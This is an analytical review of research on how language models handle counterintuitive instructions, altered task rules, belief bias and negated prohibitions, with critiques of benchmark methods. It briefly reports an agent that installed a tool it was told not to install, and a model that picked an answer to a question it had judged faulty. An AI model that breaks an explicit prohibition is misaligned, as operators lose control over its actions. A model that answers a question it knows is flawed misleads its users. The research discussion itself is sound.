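Asking models to think step by step didn't reliably help. Across all the models, it fixed 374 wrong answers and made 389 correct ones wrong. This was a weak test of written reasoning because the same prompt told models to respond with exactly one word. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote out their steps and often used them to justify the believable answer. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) examines models' internal representations to find out why they confuse the two.

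### When formal logic is the habit

Reasoning models train heavily on mathematics, so they may usually give the textbook answer. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, using inferences where textbook logic and everyday judgment differ. Textbook logic treats any "if" statement with a false first half as true, so "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", which sounds absurd in conversation. Conversely, someone who hears "You may have cake or fruit" will infer that they may have cake, although standard formal systems don't allow that inference.

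The four reasoning models accepted nearly all the inferences of the blue-car type. The researchers then told models which standard to use, and measured the result on the items where the standards disagree:

formalist bias = P(textbook answer) − P(everyday answer)

The score runs from −1 to 1. When told to use formal logic, most models scored close to 1. When told to consider plausibility, relevance and common sense, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models stayed near 0, which means they gave the two answers about equally often. No model scored below about −0.65. At that score, a model that always answered yes or no would still give the textbook answer about 18% of the time.

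The instruction to use common sense is the one that goes against these models' habit. The researchers took the everyday answers from research in logic and linguistics and didn't survey people on each item, so some of the disagreement may be with their labels rather than with common sense. But the models changed much more readily in one direction than the other, which is consistent with a habit learned in training.

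Models can also keep a conclusion for reasons unrelated to its believability. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning in which later evidence can weaken a conclusion. GPT-5.1 was right in only 3.5% of the cases where new evidence should have changed its answer from "yes" to "no".

### Familiar tasks under altered rules

In belief-bias tests, believable and unbelievable arguments can have exactly the same form, so a difference in scores between them can't come from the difficulty of the logic. Tests that change the rules of a task often lack this advantage, because the calculation usually changes too. A lower score may then mean that the model favors the ordinary answer, or only that it has had less training on the new calculation.

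Wu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chess and drawing. GPT-4 did consistently worse under the new rules, even though it usually passed checks of whether it understood them. All the models they tested added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. The habit of using base 10 should interfere with all four, so practice with the more common bases probably explains much of the difference. GPT-4 improved when it saw up to 16 worked examples, but it still did substantially worse in bases 9, 11 and 16 than in base 10.

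Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always make the usual and unusual versions of a task equally difficult. For example, recalling a note from a tune in an unusual key may require recalling it in the usual key and then converting it.

A model's wrong answers can help distinguish the two explanations. In base 9, 75 + 48 is 134. A model that falls back on base 10 will answer 123, while one that uses base 9 but forgets to carry will answer 124. If a model tends to fall back on the ordinary rule, its errors should include many more answers like 123 than other slips would produce.

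The drawing task produced errors of both kinds. When Wu and colleagues asked for upside-down or rotated pictures, GPT-4 sometimes drew a house or a penguin the usual way up, even though it correctly moved a line that the researchers had included in the picture to check its understanding. That looks like a pull towards the usual output. But some of its other drawings were turned correctly but worse in quality, and the share of GPT-3.5's drawing programs that were valid code fell from 99% to 62% for upside-down pictures. A pull towards the usual output wouldn't explain invalid code, so those failures suggest difficulty with the task.

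Models also showed evidence of belief bias on a set of logic problems that mostly agreed with common sense. They did better when the correct judgment matched how believable the conclusion was. Another version of the problems used premises rewritten to contradict common sense, a demand similar to that of the "counterfactual answering" category of *Inverse IFEval*.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), a model has to choose between a correct base-9 solution and a base-10 solution labelled as base 9. Every error is therefore a choice of the ordinary base-10 answer, but guessing would produce a 50% error rate, so only a rate clearly above that would show that the model favours base 10.

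### A penalty shootout with different scoring

Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, kept the calculation very simple. Two teams each take five shots, and the model reads a commentary and names the winner. In one altered version a team scores when it misses, in another the lowest score wins, and in another the teams earn ice cream instead of points. The researchers gave 14 models 100 games under each set of rules:

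| Model | Real rules | Misses score | Lowest score wins | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 94% | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 81% | 48% | 78% | 87% |
| Average of all 14 | 96% | 91% | 95% | 97% |

Both reasoning models in the study, DeepSeek R1 and Nemotron Ultra, answered correctly every time, and most of the other models also did well. A conflict with the rules of soccer is therefore not enough to make models fail at a short counting task.

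A simple pull towards the ordinary winner doesn't explain the remaining errors. Scoring misses and letting the lowest score win both reverse the result of every game that isn't tied, so such a pull should lower accuracy about equally under either rule. Most of the drop came when misses scored points, while GPT-4.1 mini had trouble only when the lowest score won. The models may have a more specific habit, such as associating a hit with a point, or they may have more trouble keeping track of one of the rules.

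With three solved examples, the average score was lower under every set of rules, including the real ones, where it fell from 96% to 85%. The researchers chose the questions for this condition from those that models found harder, so the examples may not have caused the drop.

Albright and colleagues also found that models were often less confident when they were wrong. They acknowledge that this doesn't show a bias towards real-world rules, because the models could have erred by chance. Counting how often the models gave each wrong answer would be more informative. About a quarter of games should end in a tie under either scoring rule, so a model that always used the real scoring would still get about 25% right when misses score. In the other games, it would always name the team that would win in real soccer. A model that miscounted would sometimes answer "both teams" instead, and its errors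 under the real rules would show how often to expect that.

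## Instructions to depart from the usual task or format

When the rules of a game change, a model has to work out a new answer. Other instructions keep the answer the same but change what the model should do with it. For example, a user might ask for a wrong option in a quiz, or for advice written without paragraph breaks. A model that knows the right option knows enough to pick a wrong one, so if it picks the right one anyway, the question's difficulty is a poor explanation for the mistake.

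### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Language models usually improve as they get larger. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which they get worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) presents the 11 winning tasks and four likely causes. The cause closest to a plausibility shortcut is a "strong prior", where the model relies on something it has memorised instead of following the instructions in the prompt. For example, a user might ask for a famous proverb with a new last word and get the proverb in its usual form. A larger model has memorised more proverbs, so it may make this mistake more often. The other causes are copying bad patterns from the training data, doing an easier task that resembles the intended one, and following misleading examples in the prompt.

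*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested still larger models, and on six of the 11 tasks performance fell with size and then rose again. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed the steady decline on all the tasks, and written reasoning steps helped further. But someone had to write the example and the steps for each task, which is little use to a person who makes an unusual request once. The contest's organisers also found tasks on which performance improved with size and then declined. Results from small models therefore don't reliably predict what large ones will do.

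### Eight kinds of unusual instruction

*Inverse IFEval* takes its name from IFEval, a standard test made of instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. Its researchers, from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, listed the conventions that training examples normally follow and then reversed them. Experts wrote the first questions of each kind, language models generated more, and people reviewed the results. The 1,012 items are 506 questions in English and Chinese versions. The table gives an example of each kind, with the lowest and highest English scores among 22 models:

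| Kind of instruction | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice sum on which every option is wrong | 6–66 |
| Deliberate flaws | Three sentences with one, two and three typos | 14–88 |
| Code without comments | A database command with no comments | 62–86 |
| Unusual format | Ten fitness tips with no list and no paragraph breaks | 16–73 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Ten easy questions, only five to be answered correctly | 14–94 |
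| Misleading resemblance | How far two people run on a 400-metre path, given their speeds | 38–71 |
| Changed instructions | Several questions that the user withdraws, then a final one | 40–85 |
| Counterfactual answering | The author of a Sherlock Holmes novel, according to a passage that credits H. G. Wells | 46–85 |

The scores for code and format may be swapped. The overall scores add up only if the set labelled code has 41 English questions and the set labelled format has 99, but the paper's description of the dataset gives 99 for code and 41 for format.

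Overall English scores ranged from 75.7 for OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort to 30.4 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 without reasoning. The conference version of the paper also raises DeepSeek-V3.1's score for deliberately incorrect answers from 0 to 28.7, although the model's overall score still reflects the zero. Scores for that kind of request still have the widest range of the eight kinds.

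A language model judge graded the responses. To check it, the researchers compared its scores with human experts' scores on two responses to each question. The first judge agreed with the experts 88% of the time. Agreement rose to 98% after they picked the most accurate judge for each kind of instruction, adjusted the information it was given and added examples of correct grading.

### One ability or several

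The researchers describe all eight kinds as measures of a single "counterintuitive ability". Their scores give reason to doubt that such an ability exists. Question correction doesn't involve an unusual instruction at all. The user asks an ordinary question, and the model has to notice that none of the options is right and say so. For deliberately incorrect answers, the model has to say false things because the user wants them. Some models are good at one and bad at the other:

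| Model | Question correction | Deliberately incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66 | 33 |
| o3-mini | 63 | 94 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 30 | 90 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6, with reasoning | 15 | 83 |

Across the 22 models, the correlation between these two English scores is about 0.03, so knowing one tells you almost nothing about the other.

A habit of going along with what the prompt seems to call for could help with one kind and hurt with the other. One question asked for the weight of an empty cup that weighs 150 grams when full of water and 100 grams after someone pours out two-thirds of the water. Claude Opus 4 calculated 75 grams, but the options only went up to 55, so it chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value". It chose an option despite having identified the question as faulty, much like the models that produced plans for tasks they had identified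 as impossible.

### The effect of written reasoning

Models that reason before answering did better overall. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 comes in versions with and without reasoning:

| | English, without | English, with | Chinese, without | Chinese, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 40 | 54 | 43 | 71 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 22 | 58 | 20 | 95 |
| Deliberate flaws | 36 | 57 | 26 | 71 |
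| Question correction | 35 | 6 | 45 | 17 |

The researchers suggest that reasoning gives a model more computation to process an odd request, plan the response and check a draft against the instruction. They base this explanation on an earlier study of other tasks and didn't test it on their own questions.

It also doesn't explain question correction, where the reasoning version did much worse in both languages. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 shows the same drop, from 27 to 11 in English and from 34 to 18 in Chinese. This resembles the rigidity of the reasoning models that rewrote a puzzle's conditions, except that here the models seem to force an answer to a question that has none. Reasoning can evidently help a model follow a strange instruction and also make it less likely to object to a flawed one. However, the two versions of each Qwen3 model had different later training, so reasoning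 may not cause all of the difference.

Doubao-Seed-1.6, ByteDance's own model, gives a cleaner comparison because it can run with or without reasoning. It scored highest with reasoning on. When the model itself determined whether to reason, its Chinese score was lower than with reasoning off. Perhaps it skipped reasoning on requests that needed it, since many of them look simple.

### Scores for newer models

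ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports overall scores for later models:

| Larger models | Score | Smaller models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.9 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 78.9 | Seed2.0 Lite | 77.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.4 | GPT-5 mini | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3 | Seed2.0 Mini | 69.3 |

Only the Seed2.0 models date from 2026. Their developer, ByteDance, helped build the benchmark and so was unusually well placed to train them for it. Even so, Seed2.0 Pro scored slightly below the 80.3 that the *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports for its predecessor.

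The best score in the table is about five points higher than o3's in 2025. Larger models didn't reliably score higher, since Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini beat GPT-5.2. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of these and may well do better. But scores on this test so far haven't risen as much as general capability has, and you can't tell from an overall score whether a model has improved at giving wrong answers, at correcting faulty questions or at neither.

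### Wrong options, opposite sentiments and doubled answers

The benchmark has no ordinary version of each question, so its results can't show directly that a model was able to do the underlying task. Farajidizaji and Raina included that comparison in their study of five Qwen3.5 models. They asked for wrong options, the opposite of a text's sentiment ("positive" for a hostile film review), and twice the answer to a word problem. Each request had three wordings, and one of the doubling prompts was "Let x be the correct answer. Return 2*x instead of x."

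Their Instruction-Following Failure Rate, defined earlier, counts only the questions that a model gets right under the normal instruction. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 quiz questions correctly when asked normally. When told to choose a wrong option, it chooses the correct one on 50 questions, including 45 of the 60 it got right before. Its failure rate is 45/60, or 75%. The simpler figure of 50 out of 100 would understate how often the model fails to follow the instruction.

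The rates below are averages over the three wordings, for one dataset from each task:

| Model size (parameters) | Reading questions, wrong option | Film reviews, opposite sentiment | Word problems, doubled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

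Failures become much rarer as models get larger, but the decline isn't steady. On two sets of science questions, the failure rate rose by 12 and 13 percentage points between the smallest model and the 2-billion-parameter one before falling. This could be a small case of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse, that reverses at larger sizes. Lucky guesses could also explain part of the rise, since they make up a larger share of the smallest model's correct answers and a model is less likely to repeat a guess.

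Wording had a very large effect on medium-sized models. When asked for the opposite sentiment of financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. It must therefore have failed less than 7% of the time with one wording and more than 84% with another. Whether a researcher concluded that this model can follow the instruction would depend almost entirely on the wording they used.

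The arithmetic exception is MultiArith, a set of 180 word problems. The failure rate rose from 5.2% at 9 billion parameters to 17.7% at 27 billion, and Farajidizaji and Raina interpret this as the largest model sometimes going back to the familiar task. But each model's rate covers only the problems it solved, and the largest model solved about 34 more than the 9-billion-parameter one. It returned the undoubled answer about 31 times. If most of those failures were on the extra problems, presumably the harder ones, the larger model would be no worse at doubling the answers that both could find. Comparing the models only on problems that both solved could settle the question.

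A low failure rate is also weaker evidence of obedience on the doubling task than on the others. If the instruction is to choose a wrong option, any option except the correct one follows it. If the instruction is to double a correct answer of 12, only 24 does. But the failure rate counts only responses of 12 as failures, so it leaves out other responses that fail to double the answer, such as 19.

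### Refusal on principle

A model may also understand a reversed instruction but refuse to say something false. Neither study distinguishes refusal from habit, but their results allow some inferences.

When asked to double its answers, the smallest Qwen3.5 model still gave the undoubled answer on about 60% of the word problems it could solve. Doubling doesn't require the model to say anything false, because the user has defined the output as twice the correct value. Small models therefore fail at reversed instructions even when following them wouldn't be dishonest. They failed more often when asked for wrong options, but those questions differ from word problems in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much honesty contributes.

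Among larger models, GPT-OSS-120B is the most plausible case of refusal on principle. It scored 33 in English and 14 in Chinese on deliberately incorrect answers, far below its scores on the other kinds of instruction. It scored 76 in English on counterfactual answering, where the correct response is also untrue but the model can attribute it to a passage instead of asserting it. A reluctance to assert falsehoods would produce this pattern, but so would training that happened to include many questions about passages and few requests for wrong answers.

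The explanation fits Qwen3 less well. With reasoning, the 235-billion-parameter model scored 95 on requests for incorrect answers in Chinese and 58 on the same requests in English. A principle against false statements shouldn't depend on the language of the request. The researchers think Qwen3 generally does better in Chinese because of who developed it. If so, uneven training would be the more likely cause.

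Individual responses seldom show why a model failed to follow an unusual instruction. When a prompt allowed Doubao-Seed-1.6 to get only one of five easy questions right, it answered all five correctly without comment. The prompt had asked for just the answers, which left little opportunity to object. A better test would invite objections and give some of the prompts an innocent purpose, such as writing the wrong options for a school quiz. If a model complied much more often when the prompt stated such a purpose, its failures on the other prompts would probably not be due to inability.

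### Judges and first words

The models that grade *Inverse IFEval* could have the same habits they are supposed to detect. Several of them, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also took the test. A model that overlooks misspelled words, for example, might miscount deliberate typos both when writing and when judging. Scoring criteria for each question reduce this risk, because the judge doesn't have to work out what a correct response contains. The researchers also checked the judge against human experts. Its 98% agreement with the experts may still be slightly too high if they measured it on the same responses they used to choose the judges.

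Errors at that rate can't explain the 45-point gap between the best and worst models, but they could easily change the order of the top three, whose English scores are within two points of each other.

They matter more for a further experiment, in which the researchers sampled up to 32 responses to each question and kept the best. Four of five models then scored close to 90 or higher, and the researchers conclude that the benchmark is within the models' capability. But one success in many tries is weak evidence, as it was with the paraphrased questions of Kim and colleagues. A model that complied only 7% of the time would score about 90. Keeping the best score also favors responses that the judge wrongly passed. If the judge wrongly passed 2% of bad responses at random, a model that never complied would get credit for 48% of the questions.

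Farajidizaji and Raina's multiple-choice method needed no judge, but it didn't let the model write out its reasoning. One prompt told the model to determine the correct option carefully and then select a different one, and the model had to do both before giving its one-letter answer. For word problems it could write a longer response, but the prompt told it not to explain. The small models might have failed less often if they could have written out the steps, given how much reasoning helped Qwen3 give wrong answers on request. The reported rates describe immediate answers, which still matter for small models because people often choose them for speed.

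Both papers draw conclusions that go somewhat beyond these measurements. Farajidizaji and Raina call task competence and instruction following distinct abilities. Their small models show that a model can have the first without the second, but the two mostly improved together as models grew. *Inverse IFEval* attributes failures to conventions learned in instruction tuning, citing the poor scores of tuned models without reasoning, but the models that did well had also been instruction-tuned. Testing the same model before and after each stage of training would identify the cause more directly.

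Some failures don't seem to come from habit. Claude Opus 4 followed the odd instruction to include typos, but put four in a sentence that should have had three. GPT-OSS-120B was marked as failing for using a numbered list after a user told it to avoid "bullet point format", which a reasonable person might take to allow numbers. The wording of a prohibition can by itself affect the result.

### Rare but legitimate requests

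*Inverse IFEval* compares its instructions to the puzzles in an IQ test, which nobody meets in daily life but which are meant to measure something general. It doesn't claim that the instructions are useful in practice. It argues that users will always make some requests that training didn't cover, and that a model's handling of extreme cases indicates how it will handle such requests.

A single IQ score is informative because people who do well on one part of the test tend to do well on the others. The comparison with IQ tests depends on this property, but the benchmark seems to lack it. Scores on question correction and deliberately incorrect answers are uncorrelated, so the average predicts little about any particular request. Scores on ordinary instructions aren't a reliable substitute. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 without reasoning ranked fifth on IFEval but fell at least eight places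 on the inverted test.

Some of the items are sensible requests. In one, the model has to create a "spot-the-error" exercise, which a teacher might want, by misspelling six adjectives in a passage and changing nothing else. GPT-OSS-120B misspelled one of the six. Anyone planning to use a model for this would learn more from trying it on a few such passages than from its overall score.

Newer tests compare instructions with a model's habits more exactly. *ReFormBench* (2026) first collects each model's answer to a question without format requirements, then asks for formats that this answer doesn't already meet. The paper also describes Harness-IF, a 2026 test for coding agents, which observes what an agent does without a rule and checks whether it obeys rules that oppose its defaults. This matters because models have different habits, and an instruction to leave out comments doesn't test a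 model that rarely writes them.

The same method would work for a safety rule, such as an order to stop a job when something looks wrong. A developer could run the job without the rule, see where the agent normally carries on, and then add the rule in the exact words that operators will use. As with the matched pairs about the car wash, the developer should also include cases where nothing is wrong. The question-correction scores suggest that the agent may fail before it gets as far as obeying the rule, because it notices a problem but doesn't treat it as a reason to stop.

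## Negated judgements and prohibitions

Many safety rules are prohibitions, such as "Never delete the backups." Without the word "never", this rule would be an order to delete them. People who mention an action to an assistant usually want it done, so a model that relied on this expectation would delete the backups.

Researchers test how models handle negation either by asking whether they agree with a negated statement or by telling them not to do something and checking whether they comply. A model could misjudge the statement "He should not rob the store" and still obey an order not to delete a file. However, researchers have sometimes presented errors in judging negated statements as failures to obey prohibitions.

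### How people read "not"

In 1983, Fischler and colleagues showed people sentences such as "A robin is not a tree" and "A robin is not a bird". As *Dogs Cannot Bark* describes, participants had less than a second to judge whether each was true. The researchers measured the N400, an electrical brain response that is larger when a word fits poorly with what came before it. "Tree" produced a larger response than "bird", even though "tree" makes the sentence true. "Tree" also produced the larger response when the sentences left out "not", so the early response seemed to depend on how closely the two nouns are related. One explanation is that readers first process the words' associations and only then work out whether the sentence is true.

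Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) doubted this two-step account because people use negation almost effortlessly in everyday life. They compared natural, informative negatives with pointless ones, such as denying that vitamins and proteins are bad for people, which nobody believes. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *True or False?*, false words produced a larger response than true ones in the informative sentences, just as they do without negation. In the pointless sentences, true and false words produced similar responses. Most prohibitions are informative, since people seldom forbid something nobody was likely to do. Readers should therefore usually take the "not" into account quickly.

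Later experiments don't all agree. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* describes an experiment that gave readers extra time by putting "It is not true that" at the start of the sentence, but the brain response still didn't reflect the negation. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* warns that researchers have no agreed way to interpret these results. An early brain response also doesn't determine the final answer, since someone whose brain reacts to "tree" can still judge correctly that a robin isn't one.

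Early language models often got the final answer wrong too. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six sets of negation problems. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), the models were often insensitive to whether a sentence contained a negation, and larger models did no better or did worse. Instruction tuning reduced the problem. All three models are now very old, so these results are mainly a reason to keep testing.

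### Whether someone should or should not rob a store

In *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford an operation that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked at a store that would be easy to rob. The models read "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery", or the same sentence with "should not", and answered "agree" or "disagree". Each model answered each version 30 times.

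To compare the two versions, Elkins and Chun converted the answers to a common scale, a step they call normalisation:

endorsement under "should" = share of "agree" answers

endorsement under "should not" = share of "disagree" answers

If a model agrees 30% of the time that a man should rob a store, it should disagree 30% of the time with the statement that he should not. Four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, seemed to fail this test badly. Their measured endorsement of the action was 24% when the wording was "should" and 77% when it was "should not".

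The raw answers, which one can recover by undoing the conversion, give a different impression:

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models disagreed with about three-quarters of the statements, whether or not they contained "not". Perhaps they overlooked the word and rejected every statement as if it recommended the act. Disagreeing with a negated statement would then express opposition to the act, but the measure counts it as support. Or the models may have leaned towards "disagree" whatever the statement was. Hasan and colleagues found a lean towards either yes or no in most of the 29 models they tested.

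Two of the dilemmas count against the idea that the small models always overlooked "not". The models agreed 52% of the time that the repairman should rob the store but never agreed that he should not. If they had overlooked the word, the two rates would be about equal. In the other dilemma, they always agreed that a soldier should fire on a building and never agreed that he should not. Elkins and Chun describe these answers as ignoring the negation, but they are consistent with each other.

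The conversion also has a logical weakness, because someone can reject a prohibition without endorsing the act. For example, a person who thinks either choice is fine can deny both that you should take the stairs and that you should not. A consistent person's answers therefore don't have to add up to 100%.

### What human coders found

In a revised version of the paper, Elkins and Chun checked their measure against human judgement. Two trained annotators read 198 of the responses, including the models' explanations. Only one response treated the act as permissible but not required, so that possibility explains little of the result. The measure had counted 102 of the responses as endorsements, but the annotators confirmed only 63, leaving 39 (38%) unconfirmed. In 25 of those 39, the explanation opposed the act, and most of the rest were undecided or refused to answer.

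After adjusting for how they chose their human-coded sample, Elkins and Chun estimate that models really endorsed the act in 34% of cases under "should" and 26% under "should not". The binary measure, averaged over all 16 models, instead rises from about 28% under "should" to about 42% under "should not". The human-coded figures are rough, since the sample included only nine apparent endorsements under "should", but they don't indicate that adding "not" makes models favour the act.

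The small models' answers were still unreliable. In 32% of their coded responses, the explanation contradicted the decision, compared with about 4% for the commercial models. The required format put the decision before the explanation, so a model had to decide before writing out any reasoning. A program that read only the decision would record the wrong view even when the explanation was sensible.

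The paper's most alarming figure, 100% endorsement by the small models, comes from a more complicated sentence: the man should not save his daughter if this means robbing the store. The small models always disagreed, which counted as endorsing the robbery. But someone could disagree because they want the girl saved, without approving of the robbery. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that the sentence changes more than the negation. When the annotators checked apparent endorsements on sentences of this kind, they rejected 46% of them.

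Written reasoning seems to make models less sensitive to wording. Elkins and Chun scored each model by the difference between its highest and lowest endorsement across four wordings, so a score of 0 would mean that wording made no difference. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it.

### A limit that citations left out

The study measured opinions about moral claims, as the revised version states. Whether models that give unstable opinions also disobey prohibitions is, in the authors' words, a hypothesis the study "motivates but does not test". The dilemmas were also deliberately hard to resolve, whereas an operator's rule normally has a clear meaning.

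Hasan and colleagues cite the audit without this limit. They write that open-source models "endorse prohibited actions", giving figures of 77% for "should not" and 100% for the more complicated sentence, and they don't mention the human coding. A reader would conclude that someone had forbidden the actions and the models had favoured them anyway. The confusion began with the audit itself, because the wording comes almost directly from the abstract of its first version, which also said that many models "interpret negated instructions as affirmations". Readers who see the figures elsewhere may not know that the authors have since narrowed their claim.

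A companion paper, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), reports 39,975 decisions by 23 models, including eight small open models whose measured endorsement rose from 29% to 80%. It is not independent confirmation, because it has the same authors, 14 dilemmas, four wordings and answer format, and lists at least 15 of the same 16 models. Some scores are identical to two decimal places, such as 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the two papers probably share much of their data. The companion paper has no human coding and still counts disagreement with "should not" as endorsement.

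Both papers also report significant wording effects in 61.9% of the model-and-dilemma pairs, although they cover different numbers of models. Other figures conflict. In the audit, the eight US models' average measured endorsement of the robbery was 98% under "should not" and 0% under the sentence about not saving the daughter. These averages are possible only if each model swung by about 80 points or more. But the companion paper reports a swing of zero for GPT-5.1, one of the eight, on its financial dilemmas, which include the robbery. Unless the authors tested the model again, at least one of these results must be wrong.

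### The same order in different words

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested orders directly. They asked 13 models 100 simple questions and required each answer to have exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Only the wording of the requirement changed, and a program counted the words in the same way each time. The main results cover 11 of the models, which answered each version three times:

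| Wording (N is the required number) | Correct length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

In a second run, models scored 18.7% with the instruction "Use no word count except N" and 49.2% with the positive instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the positive instruction but fifth with the negated one.

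Negation alone doesn't explain these differences, since "Do not fail to answer" worked as well as the positive instruction. Zhan and colleagues also tested a positive sentence that put the number last: "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". Across nine models, the usual positive instruction scored 54.9%, this version 36.7%, and the "avoid using" version 33.8%. Putting the number last therefore lowered scores almost as much as using the word "avoid".

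In each comparison, every version that contained the phrase "exactly N words" also scored higher than every version that lacked it, a pattern that Zhan and colleagues did not test separately. The phrase may have been very common in training data, and models may have learned to respond to it. If so, a negative instruction would do little harm as long as it kept the phrase.

The wording mattered even more when the order was to use a keyword exactly once. Six models succeeded 77.4% of the time with a positive order, 55.3% with direct negation and 44.3% with "avoid". They seldom repeated the word. In a slightly larger group of models, the share of answers that left it out rose from 22.8% with the positive order to 58.9% with "avoid". This looks like a plausibility shortcut, because "avoid" next to a word usually means not to use it at all. The models were apparently too cautious here, which is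 the opposite of missing a "not".

The results were closer when any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, with success rates of 89.4% for the positive instruction, 85.8% for the negated one and 80.6% for "avoid". When models had to produce JSON, a strict data format, "avoid" did best, with 20.6% compared with 13.1% for the positive instruction. Most of the JSON failures were outputs that a program could not read.

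Unclear instructions can't explain all of this. Five people all agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, but models did 12 points worse with it than with the positive instruction. Still, a model can obey an ordinary prohibition, such as an order not to delete a file, just by not doing something, whereas "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" is a negative way of stating a target and requires the model to write exactly eight words.

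### Orders to refrain

Models can often avoid something when told to. In the game Taboo, a player describes a word without using certain obvious clues. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested three fairly small models, and when nobody told them which words were forbidden, they avoided all of them only 25% to 34% of the time. Listing the words in the prompt greatly reduced violations, and reasoning helped one model further. But a ban can also make a forbidden word more likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that in 27% of the cases where a model used a forbidden word, the instruction had raised that word's probability.

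The most realistic evidence comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 60 programming tasks and scored their compliance with 256 rules placed in project files, system prompts and similar locations. The models obeyed 72.1% to 85.9% of all rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that opposed their usual behaviour. The researchers identified that behaviour from runs without the rules where they could, and otherwise by judgement.

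The average difference of 5.8 percentage points compares the rules that opposed a training habit with a total that includes them. Those rules made up about 52% of the verdicts, so they differed from all the other rules by about 12 points (5.8 ÷ 0.48). Some of that difference may be due to difficulty, and some rules that matched a habit would have been satisfied anyway. Even so, the training habits had a noticeable effect on models as strong as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

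Huang and colleagues found that agents mostly failed on rules that demand action, so prohibitions do not seem to have been the main difficulty. This suggests that the agents could handle the word "not", but the evidence is weaker if some of the prohibitions covered things they would rarely have done anyway.

An agent may also break a prohibition that it has read correctly. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that was told both to be resourceful and not to install a certain tool. It followed the general instruction and installed the tool. Neither this case nor the other tests show that strong text models often do forbidden things because they miss the "not".

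### Robots told what to leave alone

Robots provide much clearer examples of failure. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, tested models that turn camera images and a written command into movements. A positive command might name the food to put on a plate, while a negated one might ask for any food except the chips. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the task and respected the exclusion. The researchers had first trained the models on positive commands for the same tasks. In a simulation with ten kinds of scene, the success rates were:

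| Robot model | Positive commands | Negated commands | Negated commands, after training on examples of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71.09% | 1.05% | 68.85% |
| π0 | 68.20% | 15.40% | 71.25% |
| π0.5 | 92.77% | 2.60% | 88.60% |

A real robot arm running π0.5 did little better. Across five household tasks with 50 trials of each command, it succeeded in 91.6% of trials with positive commands and 12.4% with negated ones. On the cooking task, it failed all 50 trials with the negated command.

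These rates are lower than a robot would get by ignoring the command and choosing at random. With a hamburger, fries and chips on the table, for example, random choice would avoid the chips two times in three. The very low rates suggest that naming an object made the robot more likely to choose it. The rates alone don't prove this, because a robot that was confused by an unfamiliar command and did nothing would also fail.

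Training on negated commands removed most of the problem, so these robots could learn to obey exclusions. Li, Sun and colleagues also developed a method that needs no new recordings of robot movements. They inserted small additional layers into the model and trained them so that a negated command would have the same effect on the model's image processing as a suitable positive command. π0.5 then succeeded on 88.45% of negated commands in simulation and 88.8% on the real arm, with almost no loss on positive commands. But the method adapts a robot to a chosen set of negated commands, so the results are only weak evidence of how a robot would handle a prohibition that its developers did not anticipate.

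### Replacing a prohibition with a positive order

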